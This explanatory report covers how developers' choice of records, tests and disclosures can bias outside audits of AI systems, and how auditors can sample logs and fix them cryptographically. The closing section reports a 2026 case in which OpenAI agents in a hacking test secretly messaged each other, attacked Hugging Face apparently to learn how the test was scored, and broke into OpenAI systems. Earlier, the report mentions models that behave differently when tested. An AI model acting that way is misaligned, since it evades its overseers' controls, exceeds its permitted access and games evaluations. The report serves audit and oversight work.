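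Both papers assume that the company will keep its answers to the old questions consistent, because the auditor could easily catch a change by asking them again. Repeating only those questions is therefore unlikely to catch a careful cheat, so a repeat test should also include new questions of the same kind.

### When there is nothing to compare with

Outsiders can't open an ordinary account for a model that a developer uses only internally, so the auditor may have no independent source to check the developer's answers against. Goyal and colleagues' simulations, in which small neural networks acted as the auditor, show how difficult it can be to audit from those answers alone.

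The researchers had their simulated auditors estimate fairness, catch false responses and detect lies. In each task, the lowest level of access gave auditors only the model's answer. The next level gave the score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and answer, starting with those nearest the answer.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two categories). The auditing network estimated the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's average predictions for two groups. A bigger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of questions. Asking more questions had a similar effect if the network was reasonably large, while more access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's answers,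 so the answers already contain most of what the auditor needs.

The manipulation task is closest to the problem of an auditor who can't trust what the developer supplies. In this task, a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. To make each false response look plausible, the researchers took it from a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They measured the auditing network's success as the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

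With only the model's answers to go on, the auditing network did no better than chance (0.50), regardless of its size or the number of questions. A bare yes or no contains no sign of which input produced it. Adding the score behind the answer raised the average result by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. Detection therefore depended on model access, but these average gains bring the result to only about 0.69, well short of reliable detection. Using more than about 100 questions per model brought little further improvement.

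This task used 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each, and nobody knows how well the results apply to a large language model. The researchers trained the auditing networks on examples they had already labelled as honest or false, which a real auditor might struggle to obtain. Other methods might do better with the same access. A determined developer could also try to fake the hidden layers, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking an answer.

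The third task was detecting lies by four large language models, and here the auditor gained most from seeing a single hidden layer, which raised the result by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the auditing network scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it got with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. At least in this task, then, a developer that refuses to show any of the model's internals can't fully make up for it by supplying more transcripts.

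The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra access or data sometimes made them worse. An auditor would have little reason to trust such a detector on a new kind of lie, even if it was almost perfect on the old ones. Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it are a separate source of error, and auditing the company without notice does not remove it.

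## How does a developer's choice of records bias the findings?

An AI developer has 200 incident files from the past year. In 20 of them, staff broke the company's own safety rules. An outside auditor, who doesn't know this, has time to read 30 files.

If the auditor draws 30 of the 200 files at random, the chance of seeing none of the 20 with a breach is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 151/171, or about 3%. If the developer chooses the files, it can raise that chance to 100% by picking only from the 180 clean ones.

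Suppose the auditor finds no breach in the 30 files and wants to know whether the developer has a clean record or a 10% breach rate. If the files were drawn at random, this result would be certain with a clean record but would occur only about 3.2% of the time with a 10% breach rate, so it is about 31 times as likely with a clean record. An auditor who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 97% sure that the record is clean. But if the developer would have removed any files that showed a breach before handing over the 30, the auditor would find no breach in either case and should still think the two equally likely. The files would show only that the developer has at least 30 clean ones, which would be true even if 85% of its files showed a breach.

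In practice an auditor may not know how the developer picked the files. If the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer removed any files showing breaches, a 10% breach rate would produce 30 clean files about 23% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.032), and the odds fall from 31 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1. Reading more files hardly helps, because the odds can't rise above 5 to 1 until the auditor asks for more than 180 files and the developer runs out of clean ones. Even a 5% chance of this kind of removal cuts the odds to about 12 to 1. The auditor would learn more by drawing 30 files at random than by reading another 100 that the developer picked.

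Thirty files without a breach might look suspicious, so a clever developer would include a few breaches. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models how someone would choose which data to show. The best strategy is roughly to make a claim that may be better than the truth, then show plenty of data in the proportions the claim predicts. The developer in the example could pass for one with a 2% breach rate by handing over its 180 clean files and 4 of its 20 breaches. Leaving out the other 16 files would lower the apparent breach rate from 10% to about 2%. This works only if the auditor doesn't know how many files exist, which a completeness check is meant to establish. The paper also finds that having more data helps the person who chooses what to show, however little information the extra data add. An AI developer with logs of millions of conversations could find thousands to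 fit almost any claim.

### The best of several tries

A developer can choose among test results in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in the long run. On a test of 100 requests, its score will vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A developer that reports the best score from ten runs will typically report about 94%, and from 27 runs nearly 96%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 runs of the same test is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 27 is about 2 above.

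Every run in this example is genuine, and the developer reports the score accurately. But if the auditor tests the model once more, the expected score is again 90%, because the luck doesn't carry over. If the developer had instead tested different versions of the model, some of the lead would remain on a retest, since the winner might really be better than the others. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average will remain.

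*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of choice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers could test unreleased models there under anonymous labels and publish only the best. From comparisons they collected between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and the start-up Reka had one. According to the paper's later conference version, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

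The researchers submitted the same small model twice under different labels to see how much luck affected its score. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but noise inflates the published score when a developer publishes only its best one.

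The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. More variants should produce a bigger gain, so the two figures can't come from the same spread of scores. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

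The researchers' experiment with identical models suggests a figure between these. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. That is far below 100 but larger than the gap that contained four other models.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer whose model ranked 19th at the time, according to BetaKit. LMArena's business depends on people trusting its scores.

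LMArena later changed some of its rules. Its policy, updated in September (LMArena, 2025), marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. New votes can correct for luck because they come after the developer has made its choice. But if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, after the researchers found 205 that had nearly disappeared from the voting without notice, compared with 47 that it had officially marked as retired.

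The researchers had also asked for a limit on the number of private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. The September policy sets no fixed limit, and developers can still receive results privately and withdraw a model, so readers can't tell how many variants a developer tested to get a score. Readers also need to know that the version that earned the score is the one released. BetaKit reports that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to appeal to human voters and differed from the one it released, and that LMArena updated its policy in response.

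### When a chosen result is still informative

A reader who knows the number of tries can correct for them. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether an evaluator who knows how many results there were learns more from one picked at random or from the best of them.

Whether the best of several results is more informative than a random one depends on the distribution of the noise. If the noise is normal, the best of ten results is 1.54 standard deviations too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single result. The evaluator can subtract the 1.54 and get a more accurate estimate than a random result would give. If the noise is exponential, so that a result is occasionally far too high, the standard deviation of the best of ten is about 1.25 times that of a single result, and the evaluator would be better off with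 a random one. Even with normal noise, the evaluator is worse off if the developer discards every result below a pass mark and shows one of the rest.

This is of limited help to an auditor, who may not know how many tries there were. An auditor who believes there were 10 when there were 27 will correct too little and still overestimate by nearly half a standard deviation. The comparison is also with a single random result, whereas an auditor who had all ten could take their average, which varies only 0.32 times as much. And no correction is possible for files marked only "clean" or "breach", because the best 30 of 200 files will all be clean whether 20 or 150 of the 200 show a breach.

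### What to infer from silence

An auditor who can't correct for missing evidence might assume the worst about it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows when this works, using a model in which a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that it is very bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

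Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the logic with students' grades, but it applies equally to safety breaches. Suppose developers' breach rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and everyone knows that each developer knows its own rate. If only those with rates below 2% publish, the silent ones average 11%. Any silent developer with a rate below 11% would then look better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining silent ones average 15.5%, so more of them have a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

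Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to consider only a few of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. An auditor with time for 30 files is in much the same position. If each incident has a severity score from 0 to 10 and the worst of the 30 files scores 2, the auditor should assume that the other 170 score 2 or higher. That is useful, but if the files are marked only "clean" or "breach" and all 30 are clean, the auditor learns nothing about the others from the same reasoning, because each could be either.

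Unravelling stops if a silent developer might have nothing to reveal. Milgrom noted this possibility but didn't explore it, and Dye (1985) examined why managers keep quiet in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the version of Dye's model that Smith teaches, with probability p a manager has no information and can't prove it, so investors can't tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

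In the example, let p be the chance that a developer has never counted its breaches. A developer that has counted them will publish if its rate is lower than the average rate among silent developers. The cut-off t, in percent, is therefore equal to that average:

t = [10p + (1 − p)(400 − t²)/40] / [p + (1 − p)(20 − t)/20]

If one developer in five has never counted, the cut-off t is about 13.8%. Developers with higher rates stay silent, and even outsiders who reason correctly treat the worst of them, at 20%, as if its rate were 13.8%. If half have never counted, the cut-off falls to 11.7%, so more developers hide their rates and outsiders treat the worst as if its rate were 11.7%.

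The chance that a test was inconclusive can provide the same cover. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who gets a bad result stays silent, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. An AI developer could likewise keep quiet about a bad safety result if outsiders know that such tests sometimes crash or time out. It may even have a reason not to count its breaches, since not knowing the number is an honest excuse for not reporting it. An auditor should therefore find out what the developer measures before interpreting a gap in the records it hands over.

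Many readers don't draw the right conclusion when information is withheld, although the reasoning above assumes they do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. The first players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news. Many second players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI audits rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what an auditor didn't see.

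### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited for race and gender bias. It is a real-world test of what happens when organisations supply the data for their own audits and then have to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

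The choice of data can determine the result. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for warehouse and engineering jobs. The tool passes half of the men and half of the women who apply for warehouse jobs, but 40% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for engineering jobs. An auditor who receives only the warehouse data will find no difference between men and women.

Few employers seem to have published results at first. The law took effect in July 2023, and that September Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the Cybersecurity Law Report had found public results from only five companies, through its own searches and tips from lawyers and auditors.

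It is hard to tell why the other employers haven't published an audit. Some may not use a tool that the law covers, while others may have had an audit done and withheld it because they disliked the result. As in Dye's model, outsiders therefore can't assume the worst about every employer that hasn't published one. Withholding a required audit breaks the law, but that deters employers only if somebody checks who uses the tools.

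New York State's Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review criticised how the city agency handled complaints and found its compliance checks inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one. The violations are unproven, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city. But the gap suggests that a lack of reported violations was weak evidence that employers were complying. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency committed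 to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The city has a similar problem with its own AI tools, because it relies on its agencies to report which ones they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is welcome, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing.

### Selection by accident

Records lost by accident make the breach rate look too low if files that record breaches are more likely to go missing than clean files. Suppose 20 of a developer's 200 incident files record breaches. If the developer loses half of the files at random, the remaining 100 will contain about 10 breaches, and the rate will still be about 10%.

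A keyword search, for example, may find some kinds of files more easily than others. Suppose staff find the incident files by searching for the phrase "incident report", a search term the auditor may well have agreed to. Routine incidents usually have a standard form with that phrase at the top, so the search finds 90% of the clean files. Serious breaches are more likely to begin as a hurried message about an agent doing something odd, and the search finds only half of those. The auditor gets a list of 162 clean files and 10 breaches, a breach rate of 5.8% instead of 10%. The chance of seeing no breach in a random sample of 30 files rises from 3% to about 14%, so a clean record is only about 7 times as likely as this one to produce a clean sample.

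Choosing files because they are easy to export causes a similar problem, as it did with the tidy chatbot files in the sign-off example. If engineers handled a crisis over a weekend, the only record may be chat messages and the memories of the people involved. Records of the most serious incidents could easily be the hardest to collect, because people deal with an emergency first and document it later, if at all.

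Companies routinely delete old logs to save money or protect users' privacy. If a developer keeps its logs for 90 days, an auditor who arrives in December can't check what happened in June unless somebody noticed a problem in time to save the records. The surviving records are then of incidents the developer caught quickly, which makes its monitoring look better than it is.

Some events never produce a record. Suppose a filter logs each dangerous request it blocks. The log won't include the dangerous requests that the filter fails to recognise, so a worse filter produces a shorter log. An auditor who read every entry still couldn't tell how many dangerous requests got through.

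Accidental omissions also weaken the case for assuming that missing records are unfavourable to the developer. The unravelling argument depends on the developer knowing what it has left out, and a compliance officer who ran a poor keyword search doesn't know. The auditor can therefore treat the missing files as unexamined, but can't infer guilt from their absence.

Developers redact records deliberately, but their reason may have nothing to do with how bad the hidden material is. Smith notes that American companies often redact contracts they have to file with the securities regulator, and he treats this as a case where disclosure itself harms the company, for example because competitors can read it. His model of costly disclosure shows how keeping a genuine secret can also hide a bad result. The developers in the earlier example have breach rates between 0 and 20%, and all of them have counted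 their breaches. Suppose that publishing the details would help competitors, and that this would hurt a developer as much as adding 3 percentage points to its breach rate. Developers with rates above 14% will then stay silent. Their average rate is 17%, which is as bad as a published rate of 14% plus the harm from publishing it.

A reader who knew how much disclosure would harm a company could therefore still conclude that silence was bad news. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its November report, outsiders didn't know how much publishing it would have harmed the company, so they couldn't make that inference.

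## How should auditors draw the records themselves?

An auditor who picks the records doesn't have to guess how the developer chose them. Financial auditors have long worked this way, and the American rules on audit sampling date from 1983. For an AI developer, the auditor's procedure would be:

1. Define the population, meaning the records that the finding will cover.
2. Obtain a full list of them.
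3. Check that the list is complete.
4. Have the developer fix the records, so that later edits show.
5. Draw the sample.
6. Retrieve the records, or watch staff do it.
7. Report what was missing.

### Defining the population

Suppose a developer's AI agents carried out 100,000 tasks inside the company last year, and each task left one log. The developer claims that its agents hardly ever broke the rule against using access keys they hadn't been given.

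The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines a population as the data an auditor both samples from and wants to draw conclusions about. In the sign-off example, the auditor sampled from 70 releases but drew a conclusion about 100.

Accountants have ready-made units such as invoices and payments, but an auditor can count an AI agent's work by task, action or day. The developer will prefer to count by action because that gives a lower breach rate. If a typical task takes 2,000 actions and a breach involves only one of them, the same breaches can correctly be reported as 1% of tasks or 0.0005% of actions.

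Before anyone reads a log, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a breach, including whether it counts if an agent tried a key that didn't work. Otherwise, the auditor will have to decide later, about a real log, while a manager argues for leniency.

The list needs only one line per task, with an identifier, the start time, the agent's name and its permissions. That is enough to draw a sample from and exposes few secrets. The auditor should ask for the whole year even if only March looks interesting, so that the request doesn't reveal its interest in March to the developer.

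### Checking the list in both directions

The auditor checks the list against events by picking some entries and confirming from other evidence that those tasks took place and belong in the population. This catches padding, which often has an innocent cause. If 40,000 of the 100,000 entries are automatic health checks in which an agent starts up, does nothing and stops, then 300 breaches are 0.3% of entries but 0.5% of real tasks.

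This check can't reveal a task that is missing from the list. The PCAOB, the American regulator whose inspection lists KPMG obtained, warns in its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that auditors won't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. A financial auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its books can start with shipping documents and look for the matching sales. An auditor of an AI developer likewise has to find events independently of the list and check whether each one is on it.

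User complaints and help-desk messages tend to reveal tasks that went visibly wrong. Billing records also cover ordinary tasks, because somebody usually pays for a task whether or not it goes well. If the finance department charged teams for 108,000 tasks and the list has 100,000, the auditor can ask about the other 8,000.

Bills from outside the company are better evidence than internal records, provided nobody has changed the bills. If the developer forwards a spreadsheet from its cloud provider, the auditor should find out how the developer received and processed it, and test whether anyone altered it. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, requires financial auditors to do this or to test the company's controls over such data. Getting the bill straight from the provider would be simpler.

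Auditors can also check a developer's records against its computing use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use "compute accounting" to prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would account for every job its data centres ran, and the computing used would have to add up to their total capacity. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the disclosed jobs used 6.9 million, the developer has to explain the other 300,000, some of which will be idle time and repairs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the outsider needs a separate way to verify total computing use, such as knowing how many chips there are. Compute accounting is well suited to finding a secret training run, which uses a great deal of computing, but it is nearly useless for finding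 one missing agent log, because a ten-minute task uses too little to show up in the totals.

Staff may remember incidents that are missing from the list. If an engineer mentions that an agent deleted a test database in May, the auditor can search the list for that task. Under AS 1105, answers from staff alone are not enough to show that a control works, but one accurate memory can show that a list is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews and to records of how a company allocates its computing power, both of which these checks require.

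The matches roughly show how much is missing. Suppose the auditor of the developer with 200 incident files learns of 50 incidents from complaints, bills and interviews. If 40 of the 50 are in the files, the files seem to cover about 80% of incidents, which suggests a total of 200/0.8 = 250. (Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.) The 95% range is wide, from about 220 to 300, and the estimate is probably too low, because a conspicuous incident is more likely both to produce a complaint and to get a file.

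A list of records can pass every test of completeness and still not show whether the agents broke any rules, because the entries may lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures separately whether an action appears in a log and whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it. For example, a log might show that an agent called a database but leave out the query and the result.

Completeness is harder to check for AI logs than for ledgers. A sale usually leaves records with the customer and the bank, which the seller doesn't control, but an agent working on its developer's own servers may leave traces only there. Most agents also use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with one kept outside the agent's software, such as the log of the system that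 issues access keys.

### Fixing the records before the draw

Once the list has passed these checks, the developer makes a cryptographic commitment, which is a published fingerprint of the logs. A hash is enough for one file, such as a record of filter settings, but for 100,000 logs the developer can use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each log, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. If anyone changes one character in one log, the root changes.

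The developer gives the auditor the root before the draw. For each log the auditor draws, the developer supplies the log and the 17 other hashes needed to recalculate the root (17 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 131,072 logs). If the result matches, the developer has not changed the log since making the commitment. These proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB.

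The commitment only works if the developer makes it before the draw. Otherwise, a developer that learns the auditor wants log 48,213 can edit that log and then calculate a root that matches the edited version. The auditor shouldn't choose the random numbers before the commitment either, because if they leaked, the developer could renumber the logs so that the sample missed the bad ones. One solution is to agree on a formula that turns a future public number, such as Saturday's lottery result, into a sample. If the developer commits to the logs on Friday, neither side can influence which ones are drawn.

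A developer that makes its commitment two weeks after receiving notice has still had two weeks to edit the logs. It is better to commit continuously, as the agents work. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that does this. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. The software groups the entries into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's published hash, and puts the result on a public blockchain:

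R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

Here M_t is the root of batch t, R_t is the hash published for that batch, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the hash published for the next batch no longer matches the remaining records.

In tests on simulated workloads, the full system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, as well as every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. With batches of 100, publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. These figures leave out the engineers' time, which would probably be the main cost of connecting such a recorder to every agent in a large company.

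Most audits wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues see a use for one when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, but say that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when they have. An auditor is an outsider both sides have already accepted, so the developer could e-mail it a 32-byte hash every night. Someone outside the company still needs to hold the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

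The prototype also lets an auditor read some entries without seeing the rest. It encrypts every entry with a separate key, and the developer hands over keys only for the entries the auditor draws. This might make developers more willing to commit to all their logs, including the sensitive ones.

A commitment proves that nobody altered the records afterwards, but they may have been false from the start, or incomplete like the signed e-mail log in the earlier example. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder isn't designed to ensure completeness, and concede that new entries may be false once somebody has taken over the computer that runs the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents to make tampering with their logs evident. This is good advice, but auditors still need to check that the logs are complete.

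Auditors may be able to test whether some records are true by repeating the recorded computations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes re-running a random sample of them and comparing hashes of the results. The record has to include details such as the type of chip, because different chips round numbers differently. This could expose a false record of a model's output, but it couldn't show whether the agent then deleted a file, since that happens outside the model.

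Secure hardware can tie a test result to the model that produced it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) loaded a model, the auditor's test code and the test questions, all encrypted, into a protected section of a computer. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of everything it loaded. The developer can't attach the score to a different model, and it never sees the questions. The prototype used a small, compressed Llama model and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The researchers expect suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, and the method applies to tests of models, not to incident files.

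### How many records to read

Before drawing the sample, the auditor can work out how many logs it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a share p of the logs contain a breach, one random log is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random logs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

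n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of logs, so a sample of 299 works as well for a million logs as for 100,000. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the sampling standard, likewise lists population size as having a negligible effect on sample size when the population is large. When the population is small, a smaller sample is enough. If five of 100 releases lack a sign-off, a sample of 45 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, though with so few files the auditor could reasonably read all 100.

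The formula also shows how high the breach rate could be when the auditor reads n logs and finds no breach. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Finding no breach in 300 logs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1%, or 1,000 breaches in 100,000 tasks. The rule also applies to completeness checks. If the auditor finds 50 events independently and all 50 are on the list, the list could still be missing up to about 6% of such events.

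The PCAOB gives financial auditors a similar benchmark. If they can tolerate a 5% failure rate and find no failures in 60 records, they may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. The PCAOB's example doesn't cover exactly one failure. If the true rate were 5%, auditors would find at most one failure in 60 records about 19% of the time. That is more than the 5 to 10% risk the standard gives as an example, so an auditor who finds one failure should read more records.

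A tolerable rate of 5% makes sense for missing approvals on invoices, since a payment can be proper even if nobody initialled it. But when an AI agent uses a key it shouldn't have, the breach may cause harm directly. AI auditors will often care about rates far below 5%, so they will need larger samples than accountants are used to.

Auditors may also need larger samples because agents' logs are hard to read. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach, but an agent's log can run to thousands of lines. If auditors notice only half the breaches in the logs they read, they need 598 logs instead of 299 to detect a 1% breach rate.

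A computer should choose the logs at random. Under the Irish standard, haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks records without a system, is not appropriate for statistical sampling. Taking every 50th record is acceptable if the records have no pattern that repeats at the same interval, but agents often run on schedules. If every 50th task is the same nightly backup, the sample could consist entirely of backups. Reading all the logs from one week is an even worse basis for conclusions about a year, because neighbouring records tend to be similar.

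### Rare and severe failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe breaches. Suppose ten of the 100,000 tasks involved one, such as an agent copying customer data to an outside server. A random sample of 299 logs has about a 3% chance of including any of the ten, and even 2,995 logs have only a 26% chance. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to read about 26,000 logs.

Financial auditors avoid this problem by not relying on sampling for the most important items. Under AS 2315, they examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample from the rest. Invoices are easy to separate this way because the auditor can sort them by amount. Logs have no amount to sort by, so the auditor needs some other sign that a log may be serious.

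The developer's monitoring system will have raised alerts about some tasks, and users or staff will have reported others. The auditor should add flags that the developer didn't choose, for example by running an automated search over all 100,000 logs. AS 1105 allows auditors to examine every item when they can automate the procedure effectively, and an AI model might read all the logs in a day. People would still have to read a random sample of the logs the model didn't flag, to find out what it misses.

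Suppose the flags pick out 1,000 logs, and the auditor reads all of them. Another 9,000 come from agents with unusually wide permissions, and the auditor reads a random tenth of those. The auditor then reads a random 900 of the remaining 90,000.

| Group | Logs | Logs read | Breaches found | Logs represented by each one read | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
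| Wide permissions, not flagged | 9,000 | 900 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| All others | 90,000 | 900 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,800 | 88 | | 340 |

For each group, the auditor multiplies the number of breaches found by the number of logs that each sampled log represents, then adds up the results. (Financial auditors who divide their records into groups also estimate each group separately and add the estimates.) The total is an estimated 340 breaches, or 0.34% of tasks.

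Dividing the 88 breaches by the 2,800 logs read would give a breach rate of 3.1%, about nine times too high, because the auditor deliberately included the most suspicious logs. For the same reason, AS 1105 bars auditors from projecting results from specially selected items to the whole population. If the auditor had read only the flagged logs, the report would have listed 80 breaches and missed the other 260 or so. Judging by the random draws, the flags seem to have missed about three-quarters of the breaches.

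The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from about 160 to 870 breaches. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two breaches in the last group, because each of them stands for 100. In this example, a plain random sample of 2,800 logs would give a slightly more precise total, with a standard error of about 110 breaches instead of 140. The auditor accepts a less precise total to be sure of reading the worst cases that anybody noticed. A plain random sample would include only about two of the 80 flagged breaches, and if ten of those 80 were severe, it would have a 75% chance of missing all ten.

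The auditor could still miss severe breaches that nobody noticed. If ten of them were among the 90,000 ordinary logs, the auditor's sample of 900 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Reading more logs at random would improve those odds slowly. Better flags would help more, and so would the complaints and interviews from the completeness check.

### Retrieving the records and reporting the gaps

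The auditor should retrieve the sample as soon as possible after the draw, preferably straight from the storage system. Under AS 1105, evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. The IAASB, which sets the international rules on evidence, proposed revisions to them in August (IAASB, 2026), and its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

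If the developer won't let the auditor into the storage system, the auditor can sit next to the engineer who retrieves the logs, read each search command before she runs it and keep a copy. A command that searches only for completed tasks, for instance, would leave out every task that crashed. The auditor then recalculates the root from each log to confirm that it matches the commitment.

Under the British and Irish standards, an auditor can replace a sampled record if the test doesn't apply to it, for example because somebody cancelled the task before the agent started. If the log of a real task has disappeared and no other evidence shows what happened, the auditor has to count it as a failure, because replacing it could hide a breach. The PCAOB's rule is similar, but auditors should also consider why they couldn't examine the record.

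Suppose the auditor draws 59 logs and finds 56 clean and three missing. If the auditor ignores the missing logs, the highest plausible breach rate is about 5% by the rule of three. Counting all three as breaches raises it to about 13%. The auditor should report both figures, identify the missing logs and give the developer's explanation for each. Some readers may treat an unjustified gap as a reason to think worse of the developer (an adverse inference), but only if the auditor reports it.

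## What did record selection do in the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes which files the investigators had at each stage and what they could conclude from them, so readers can see how the choice of records affected the findings. Readers of an audit usually see only its final version.

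### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July but spent six days there over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' files support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The period leaves out the message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

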